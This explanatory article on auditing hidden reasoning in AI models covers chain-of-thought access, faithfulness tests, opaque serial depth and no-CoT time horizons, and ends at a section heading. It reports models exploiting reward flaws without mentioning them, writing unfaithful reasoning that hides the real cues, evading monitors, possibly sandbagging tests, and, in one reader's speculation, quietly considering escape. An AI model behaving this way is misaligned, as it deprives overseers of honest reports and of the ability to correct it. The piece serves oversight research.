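# Hidden reasoning in AI systems: how to audit it, explain its results and decide when to trust it

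## What hidden reasoning is and from whom it is hidden

Hidden reasoning is work that an AI system does between receiving a question and answering it, and that some or all of the people who depend on the answer cannot see. Sometimes the work exists as text, but a company withholds it. Sometimes the text is available but leaves out what produced the answer. In other cases the work never becomes text, because the model carries it forward as numbers. The topic became a practical concern after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Developers and safety researchers have since used this written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so it matters who can read it and how much it leaves out.

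### From tokens to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the model runs its input once through a stack of layers. This run is a forward pass, and the numbers that the layers compute are activations. The activations at the top of the stack determine the next token. The model adds that token to the text and begins another pass.

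Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The example comes from Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers, and the answer is 21. A model that answers at once has to arrive at 21 inside the forward pass that produces it, and any numbers it needs on the way exist only as activations. A model that writes its steps can use Euclid's method of repeated division:

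- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder before zero is the answer. Once the model has written 147, later passes can read it instead of recomputing it. A person can use the same lines to check the work and, if the answer is wrong, find the division that failed.

This written working is the model's chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes someone makes while solving a hard maths problem. The model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation, and writing notes lets it continue from there.

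Users of earlier chat models got a chain of thought by asking for one, typically with the words "think step by step". Reasoning models such as o1 produce one without being asked, because developers train them to. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two resulting differences. First, a chat model's step-by-step text is part of its answer, so it has to look helpful and harmless, whereas developers treat a reasoning model's chain of thought as a private workspace during training and do not penalise what appears there. Second, a reasoning model's training rewards good final answers, which favours whatever written reasoning helps to reach them. Both differences make a reasoning model's text better evidence of how it works than a chat model's, provided that developers leave the text alone.

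### Three ways to lose sight of the working

The divisor problem can illustrate all three forms of hidden reasoning. Suppose the model writes out the three divisions, but the company that runs it shows the user only "21". The reasoning is withheld. It exists as ordinary text that somebody can read, and the overseer's difficulty is getting access to it.

Now suppose this problem was in the model's training data, and the model recalls the answer but writes out the divisions anyway. Every line is true and anyone can read it, but the lines played no part in producing the answer, so more access does not help. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the answer. They have to test for faithfulness by experiment, because an unfaithful chain of thought can look exactly like a faithful one.

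Or the model may carry out the divisions in its activations and write only the result. This is latent reasoning, and to follow it an overseer needs tools that can analyze the activations, which are numbers. All language models do some latent reasoning, since each forward pass is a computation that nobody reads, so the practical issue is how much they do. Some designs increase the amount, such as the looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. On 1 September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used this technique in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth here means roughly how long a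 chain of computation can run before the model has to write something down.

Reasoning can be hidden in all these ways in a single system. The provider may withhold the chain of thought, which may also be incomplete, and the model may do much of its reasoning in activations. An overseer who gets access to the text would then still see only part of the reasoning.

### What the companies show

OpenAI explained why it hid o1's reasoning in its 2024 announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It argued that a hidden chain of thought could help it monitor the model for signs such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This required the model to write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. The company also did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought directly, so it showed them only a summary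 written by a model. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. A later developer article, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the only reason.

The safety argument has support from outside OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, considers whether developers should make chains of thought visible so that users can report problems. It warns that this could backfire because a company that publishes its model's chains of thought has legal and reputational reasons to train them to look safe, and they may then stop reflecting what the model does. The paper makes no recommendation either way. Its argument depends on a prediction about how companies respond to embarrassment, and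 it supports keeping the text from the public more strongly than keeping it from an auditor bound to confidentiality. Competitive advantage is a separate reason to hide the text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's decision it explains.

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all settled on much the same practice for businesses that use their models through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to call a model.

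According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, but it counts and bills them. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, about 86%, were reasoning that the customer paid for but could not see. Customers can ask for a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first require the organisation to verify itself. They can also receive the reasoning as an encrypted block to send back with the next request. These instructions use GPT-5.5 as their example. *Using GPT-6* says that the existing interface features carry over to the newer family, including reasoning that persists between calls, and does not list access to the raw text among the new features.

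Anthropic now withholds reasoning that it used to show. According to an earlier guide in Chinese, *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking"), Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the full text from the Claude 4 models had to ask the sales team. In the current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can choose either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on the newer models and lets the answer start to appear sooner. Anthropic sends the full text only in encrypted form. It also encrypts some passages separately for safety reasons, and several of its models may refuse requests to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

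Google returns only the final output by default, according to *Gemini thinking*. Customers can turn on summaries of the reasoning, but a summary may be empty, for instance when the request was simple or the model's intermediate work consisted of images. Every thought step comes with an encrypted signature that represents the model's reasoning state. The examples in *Gemini thinking* use Gemini 3.5, but Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* shows that Google's newest top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, uses the same interface. Google bills that model's thinking tokens at the same rate as its answer.

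The customer cannot read the encrypted blocks, but the provider can, because Anthropic's server decrypts them to rebuild the original reasoning when a conversation continues. A business that may later have to account for a decision therefore has a reason to keep the blocks, and to settle by contract whether the provider would ever open them. The documentation for the blocks does not discuss this use in oversight.

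*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared six providers as of March 2026 and found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw reasoning both in their applications and through their APIs. It listed OpenAI and Google as showing summaries in both places, and Anthropic as showing a summary in the application and raw reasoning through the API. The Anthropic API entry does not match the company's current documentation. Raw reasoning is also available from open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. For example, anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gets its raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's hosted models "will not offer" for now, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

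The table sets out what each party can see of a system's working. The entries for applications reflect the position in March 2026.

| Who is looking | Chain of thought | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| User of a chat application | A summary from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; full text from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral | None |
| Business customer using an API | From OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: an optional summary, an encrypted block and a bill that includes the hidden tokens; full text from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral | None |
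| Developer of the model | Full text | All, as numbers |
| Outside auditor | The same as a business customer, unless the developer grants more | None, unless the developer grants access |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Full text | All, as numbers |

No one in the table, including the developer, can see reasoning that a chain of thought leaves out until someone recovers it by experiment or from the activations. The table also omits people who are affected by a system but may never use it. A loan applicant, for example, sees only what the bank passes on from the system that assesses the application.

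*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested the quality of OpenAI models' legal reasoning on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers never received the raw chain of thought, and the summary was often empty. They judged that even a full summary would be compressed and possibly unfaithful, with nothing reliable in it to score, so they assessed only the final answers. An auditor with no special agreement would have the same limited access.

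Developers and outside inspectors may still examine reasoning text that is withheld from customers. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors all of the model's activity during internal use, including chains of thought, and that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring and on independent external safety testing. But the company that monitors the model also sells it, and customers who see only a summary cannot repeat the check. How much outside inspectors can see depends on what each developer allows.

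### Why written reasoning might be informative

An overseer with the full text still needs some reason to believe that it contains what matters. Korbak and colleagues offered two.

The stronger reason is necessity, since models have to write things down on hard tasks. The argument comes from the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Within a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. A later pass can draw on activations from earlier passes, but these too feed only into higher layers. A result that emerges in a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

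Finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by Euclid's method takes three divisions, few enough that a capable model might do them without writing anything down. For two numbers of a hundred digits each, the method takes about two hundred divisions on average, and each depends on the remainder from the one before. An ordinary model couldn't be expected to do that many sequential steps in one pass through its layers. The chain of thought then serves as working memory, and the model uses the information in it.

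Korbak and colleagues added a second claim, that humans can by default understand this working memory. The architecture does not guarantee this, because a model could in principle use words with private meanings. They expect otherwise because models learn from vast amounts of human writing and tend to go on using language as people do. Even when a task requires a model to reason in text, the model may write out only the innocent part of a plan and work out the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues also left open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They thought this likely for acts that need planning and concealment, such as sabotage, and less likely for harms that a model could cause in a single careless or hostile step once people trust it with high-stakes work.

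The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they do not need to. Some have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting flaws in their tests. This propensity makes a monitor useful on easy tasks too, but a model might lose the habit, for example if training penalised long reasoning or if the model became aware of being watched. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of the success of monitoring so far came from necessity and how much from habit. An incriminating sentence is worth acting on whether the model wrote it from necessity or habit, but a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the task was easy enough to do without one.

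### Why the authors called it fragile

Both reasons depend on how developers currently build and train their models. Training that rewards only correct outcomes gives a model no particular incentive to keep its reasoning legible, and earlier research suggested that language models could drift from readable English under such rewards. Developers who grade the chain of thought directly, for brevity or inoffensive wording, may get text that scores well but reflects the model's decisions less accurately. Korbak and colleagues did not reject such grading outright, because it might also make models reason more safely.

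Training can also affect the written reasoning in less obvious ways. The same parameters usually generate both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning as well. A developer who uses a monitor to find cheating, and fixes the training environment each time, may over many training runs end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor misses. Changes in architecture could also undermine the argument from necessity, because a model that can run long chains of computation in its activations no longer has to write them down.

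Later evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The company's 2025 study of two of its large training runs found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training described above, did not materially reduce what a monitor could learn from the text. It also noted that larger models do more computation per token, so they can do more thinking in activations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. It also judged Astra better aligned overall. Still, the decline came within fourteen months of the warning, in a flagship model from a company that names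 readable reasoning as a core research goal.

Someone responsible for overseeing such a system therefore has several things to find out, and it makes sense to take them in roughly this order:

1. How much can the model work out without writing anything down?
2. Where it does write, does the text reflect what produced the answer?
3. If many lines of reasoning run at once, how can anyone audit them all?
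4. Where the reasoning exists only as numbers, what can researchers read from them?
5. What can one honestly tell a person affected by the decision?
6. If the reasoning stays out of reach, what else could justify relying on the system?
7. Which norms and rules would keep reasoning readable in future models?

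## Estimating how much a model can think without writing it down

Researchers can estimate a model's capacity for unwritten reasoning from its design or its behaviour. To estimate it from the design, they count the operations in the longest chain the model can run between one readable step and the next. This gives an upper limit, which a developer can calculate before training begins. Behavioural tests require a finished model. Testers ask it to answer immediately, with no written steps, and see how hard a problem it can still solve. The two methods give different impressions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the model's longest chain as modest, but in tests it solved far harder problems without writing than its predecessors could.

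### Opaque serial depth

The simplest measure of depth would be the number of layers, but it is not always clear what counts as a layer. Developers could count a normalisation step as its own layer or as part of the one next to it, and an attention layer, which combines information from many tokens, does more than a plain linear layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids these problems by using a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

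The estimate treats the model as a circuit, which here means a plan of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate carries out one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Gates that do not depend on each other can work simultaneously, but a gate that uses another gate's result has to wait for it. The time the calculation has to take therefore depends on the longest path from input to output rather than the number of gates. The length of this path is the depth of the circuit.

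The worked example is a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and outputs one number. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then replace any negative result with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input, so there is nothing to add. It needs one step to multiply and one to replace negatives, which makes 2. The four neurons work in parallel and count once.
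- The second hidden layer needs one step to multiply, two to add and one to replace negatives, which makes 4. The addition takes two steps because a gate can add only two numbers at a time and there are four products.
- The output needs one step to multiply and two to add, which makes 3.

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making a model wider adds little depth because the additions can be done in pairs. Adding four numbers this way takes two rounds, adding 1,024 takes ten, and adding about a million takes twenty. Each extra layer, by contrast, adds the same amount of depth.

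Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than necessary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise a huge table of stored answers could replace any calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally infeasible. Researchers instead write down one circuit that works and measure its longest path, so published figures are upper bounds on the true depth.

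One more step turns this into a measure of hidden reasoning. A model that writes a long answer amounts to one very large circuit, since every token feeds into the passes that follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in that circuit as readable, including the question, the answer and, for an ordinary model, each token of the chain of thought. The count starts again at every readable point. Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch that remains between readable points:

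opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all readable points u, of Depth(f_u)

Here f_u is the function that computes point u from the readable points it depends on. For an ordinary language model, this is the depth of a single forward pass, no matter how many tokens it writes.

The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worked out bounds by hand for the company's open-weight Gemma 3 models. At maximum input length, the bounds were 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length matters even less, contributing 8 × log2(32,768), or 120, of the smallest model's 4,490 steps.

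A step in these totals is a single arithmetic operation, and there is no known rate for converting steps into inferences or moves in a plan, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing designs. Complexity theory gives some reason to think that a limit on depth restricts planning. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can solve certain problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time by working through them in sequence, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an overseer cannot use them to work out how long a plan has to be before a particular model must write part of it down.

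### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that choice to the user. They suggested testing either whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a point contains, or whether training pushed the point towards human language and not strongly towards anything else.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the test based on training into a fixed standard. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their standard sets three main conditions:

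1. The model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material at that point. This can be text, code, images or audio.
2. The developer has not added other kinds of output, such as raw activations or a private vocabulary.
3. The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

Without the last condition, a developer could translate a model's activations into long blocks of text, translate them back for the next step, and argue that all the reasoning passes through language. Text detailed enough to rebuild the activations would be a code for them, whatever the words appeared to mean.

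Sheffield and colleagues also require that no training signal pass backwards through the token. During training, corrections flow from later computation to earlier computation, and choosing a token normally interrupts that flow. Without this interruption, training could reshape the model's intermediate outputs in small steps into whatever served the next layers best, and nothing would keep them close to language.

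These conditions all concern the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use, so a developer can work out a model's depth before paying to train it, when choosing another design is still cheap. The drawback is that depth does not reflect how ordinary later training changes the text. The depth may stay the same even when reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish, a penalty for long reasoning reduces it to fragments, or a technique teaches the model to fold several written steps into one forward pass.

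Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible. They decided against it because developers would then have had a reason to train it to look clean, and nobody could have known the result in advance. A low depth therefore supports the claim that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but it does not show that an overseer will understand the text or that the text is honest.

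### From one pass to millions of steps

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it), and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms of the width and length are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width would add only 240 steps, and doubling the length of the text would add only 60.

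The estimate also depends on the counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, so each step can do more work. For Gemma 3 1B, they count at most 73 steps in each of 22 layers and 79 in each of the other 4, for a total of 1,922 for the layers. This is less than half of DeepMind's total for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way.

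If a looped version of the 60-layer model runs its whole stack twice before each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. Looping need not make a model unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. According to Hashim, looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller and cheaper model. But it also makes it easy to add depth. Among open-weight models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and little growth in depth in recent years. They estimate that even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary scaling.

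The design of the loop can greatly affect how much a looped model can think without writing it down. In one variant, the loops share their stored activations, so a result from a late loop on one token can enter an early loop on the next. Depth then grows with the number of tokens, and the model can continue an unreadable chain of reasoning through the whole text. An overseer who knows only that a model is looped can't tell whether it works this way.

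Recurrent networks pass an internal state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their depth, the longest path through the computation, therefore generally grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Some modern recurrent designs are much shallower. Mamba, for example, usually runs one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer.

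The standard example of a latent-reasoning design is Meta's COCONUT, which feeds the model's final-layer state back into its first layer without choosing a token. Each latent step adds the depth of a full pass, so a thousand steps in the 60-layer model give a total depth of 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million. Designs that feed back a blend of several possible tokens count the same way, because the blend is not a word from the model's initial training. These totals assume that nobody can read the latent states, which a later section discusses.

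The full-bandwidth transformer, published in 2026 by Wang and colleagues, could go further still, because it can pass an unreadable state from token to token throughout its context while also writing ordinary text. That text may meet every condition for being readable, but the longest path bypasses it. If the 60-layer model did this for all 131,072 tokens, the same arithmetic would give an upper limit of about 676 million on the length of that path. An overseer could have a complete and fluent chain of thought and still have no assurance that long reasoning passed through it.

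| Design | What carries unread work forward | Depth of the 60-layer example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations, within one pass | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run twice | Activations, through two runs of the layers | 10,320 |
| General recurrent network | A state passed from token to token | Grows with the length of the text |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | The model's internal state, fed back as input | About 5.2 million |
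| Full-bandwidth transformer, 131,072 tokens | A state passed alongside the text | Up to about 676 million |

Euclid's method needs about 200 divisions for hundred-digit numbers. If one layer could do a whole division, which is a generous assumption, the standard model could do 60 divisions in a pass and the looped model 120, so both would have to write down a remainder before going on. A latent-reasoning model that takes a thousand latent steps runs 60,000 layers in sequence, so it could finish without writing anything.

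These are differences in capacity, and a model with room for a million steps may never have learned to use them. Developers have not shown that latent reasoning beats written reasoning at the scale of the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed experts for *Loss of oversight*, and they disagreed about whether designs that use latent reasoning will become dominant.

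A high depth figure can also be an artefact of how depth is defined. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has far more depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their own definition, which counts a long series of operations that each take very little compute as if it were substantial reasoning. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, also has unusually high depth per layer, but they do not dismiss its figure, because the depth comes from recurrent components that they find somewhat concerning. An auditor who receives a depth figure should therefore find out which parts of the model the longest path runs through.

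Depth also does not measure parallel work. Any number of agents communicating in text have the same depth as one of them working alone, because each message counts as a readable step.

### Solving problems with no written steps

Behavioural tests measure what a model has learned to do with the depth it has. The tester gives it problems whose difficulty is measured by how long they take a person, and asks for immediate answers. The tester then fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time and finds where it crosses 50%. That point is the model's time horizon without a chain of thought, or "no-CoT time horizon". A horizon of three minutes means that the model, answering almost immediately, solves about half the problems that take people three minutes.

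Greenblatt (2025) applied this to mathematics in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* and found that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and that horizons were doubling every nine months. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, used 43 sets of problems from many fields. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the study found that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes and that horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019.

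Astra broke with that trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before the model's release, AISI measured its horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the training data, which would let the model recall answers instead of working them out. AISI also had limited time for the tests.

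*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December 2026, concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave details in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* ("Has AI learned mental arithmetic, and can it evade monitoring?", 2026). The article put Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes of work for a strong competition student, compared with at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. It also described recent models as better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

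The jump is 8.6-fold over one predecessor in the September figures and nearly sevenfold over the best earlier result in the December figures. Both sets of figures come from one institute and one subject, so tests on other kinds of problem are a useful check.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, ran Astra on 37 of the original 43 sets. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made the horizon very hard to calculate, because fitting the curve requires some problems that the model fails, preferably long ones. The 31 sets with short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed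 the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their overall judgement was 15 to 40 minutes.

A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of a new collection of two-to-four-hour problems. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions. But results on individual sets suggest that the choice of imaginary problems isn't the only difficulty. Where the researchers could estimate a separate horizon, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a task of monitoring another AI's actions, which is too uneven for a single number to describe. The reader's conclusion that any overall horizon is probably above eight minutes is safer.

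| Model | Problems | Estimated horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Many fields | About 3 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Mathematics | About 40 minutes, as Phoenix reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Many fields, with ten imaginary sets | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

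Even the lowest estimates for Astra are well above the central estimate for GPT-5.5, although that estimate was uncertain, with a range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The increase also came earlier than the *Think Fast* team had expected, which was for horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, according to a summary of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

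The estimate also depends on the success rate required, falling from 19 minutes at 50% to only a minute and a half at 80%. The 80% figure is more useful for judging whether a model can be counted on to do hidden work, and the 50% figure is more useful when the worry is a harmful act that needs to succeed only once.

The result also depends on the prompt. Greenblatt found that repeating a problem in the prompt substantially improved performance in mathematics. In the follow-up, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after a problem raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers hold no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. The longest unreadable path hardly changes, so unwritten ability can increase with almost no added depth.

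Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not try hard on such tests, or may deliberately underperform, in which case the tester will underestimate its ability. Training the model on similar problems could draw out more of that ability, but might also teach it something new. An auditor should therefore report the prompts and the amount of extra training, and treat the result as the ability the model showed under those conditions.

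### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked Astra's improved performance to looping. The claim rests on an anonymous source, and the system card's section on data and training does not cover the architecture, so Astra's use of looping is plausible but not established.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is compatible with looping, since running the layers twice instead of once doubles the depth in the worked example. If his statement is accurate and counts every unreadable path, it rules out the designs at the bottom of the earlier table, where depth is a thousand or more times that of a single pass. Even if Astra loops, it would then be much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model that can reason at length in its activations.

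The statement is less informative about how much changed from one OpenAI model to the next. GPT-4 is closed, so outsiders cannot turn the ratio into a number of steps, and Pachocki did not explain how OpenAI measured depth. GPT-4 may also be the wrong baseline, because Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

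Two or three times the depth might produce a horizon more than eight times as long, because human working time need not rise in proportion to depth. A model that can do a few more dependent operations may solve whole classes of problems that it failed before. Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 fit this explanation. Astra scored 100% on a task that involves following a chain of references, up from 63% for GPT-5.5, and 100% on causal reasoning, up from 44%. It improved little or not at all on some language tasks that need less step-by-step work.

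Other explanations are possible. Contamination may account for part of the gain in mathematics. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing, as do models with some architectural changes. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but they judge the public evidence consistent with greater depth. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing Astra's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

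For oversight, the measured ability matters more than its cause. Readers of the follow-up disagreed about how worrying that ability was. One argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought was enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help, and that it could do this any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies were competent and the figures were not an underestimate.

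Repetition helps only to a limited extent, because a standard or simply looped transformer can join many short passes into one long train of thought only through the text. OpenAI's tests suggest that this limit still applies to Astra. When Astra needed written steps to solve a mathematics problem, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the work.

Long calculations and elaborate plans should therefore still leave traces in Astra's chain of thought, but an overseer can no longer assume that shorter work will. Without writing anything down, Astra can now often solve math problems that take a strong student up to half an hour.

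## Testing whether the written reasoning can be relied on

The tests of unwritten reasoning show how much GPT-6 Astra could leave out of its text, but not how much it or any other model leaves out in practice. To measure that, researchers give a model a question with an added detail that should not affect the answer. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the detail. Models did poorly in early tests. Many researchers now ask whether an overseer can detect particular behaviour from the text, rather than whether the text is complete. By that standard, most reasoning models of 2025 did fairly well, but OpenAI's newest flagship has done worse than its predecessor.

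### The hint test

Suppose a tester turns the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 into a multiple-choice question with the options 7, 21, 33 and 42. The test has four steps.

1. Ask the question as it stands and record the answer, say 21.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 42.
3. Compare the two answers. If the model still answers 21, the cue had no visible effect, and the tester sets the question aside. If the model now answers 42, the cue probably caused the change, because nothing else in the question is different.
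4. Read the chain of thought from the second run. A faithful one gives the professor's opinion as a reason. An unfaithful one contains an argument for 42 and no professor.

This example would not mislead a capable model, so testers use questions on which the model's answer is less certain. The method is useful because testers know part of the true cause of the answer, having planted it themselves, and they don't need access to the model's activations. However, they learn nothing about influences they did not plant.

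Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, chat models that wrote out their steps when asked, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some prompts included an answer suggested by a user, while others included worked examples in which the correct option was always A. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 sets of problems. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting an answer the cue had favoured, and only one mentioned the cue. On questions about people, the models also gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

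Reasoning models did better, but they still usually failed to mention the hints they used. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint and counted how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. One hint, of a kind an overseer would want to know about, told the model that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Anthropic also trained models in settings where it had planted a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

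### Why models leave hints out

A hint like "the answer is 42" takes no work to use. The model can pick up the number and choose it within one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. These rates therefore may not show that a chain of thought usually conceals the real reason for an answer. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity implies a different result when the model has to work something out before it can use the cue.

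METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether written reasoning can be relied on in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models clues that they could use only after a calculation. When the calculation was too long to do silently, the models nearly always wrote it down, and a reader could see that they were using the clue. Researchers at Google DeepMind also distinguished that year between written reasoning that computes an answer and written reasoning that justifies an answer the model already has.

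One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict this. Both of its models mentioned hints less often on a set of graduate-level science questions than on an easier set of general questions, although harder questions should require more writing. But the hints were just as easy to use on the harder questions, and a model has more use for an easy hint when it cannot solve the problem itself.

How reassuring the reply is depends on which behaviour the overseer is worried about. A long sabotage effort would probably need written planning, but flattery and prejudice would not. A model that assesses loans can mark down applicants from a certain neighbourhood without any planning, and its written reasons can cite income and debt as they would for anyone else. Which cues count as hard also changes as models improve. Astra can solve much longer problems without writing, so it might not need written reasoning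 to use a cue that the models METR tested in 2025 could use only with it.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

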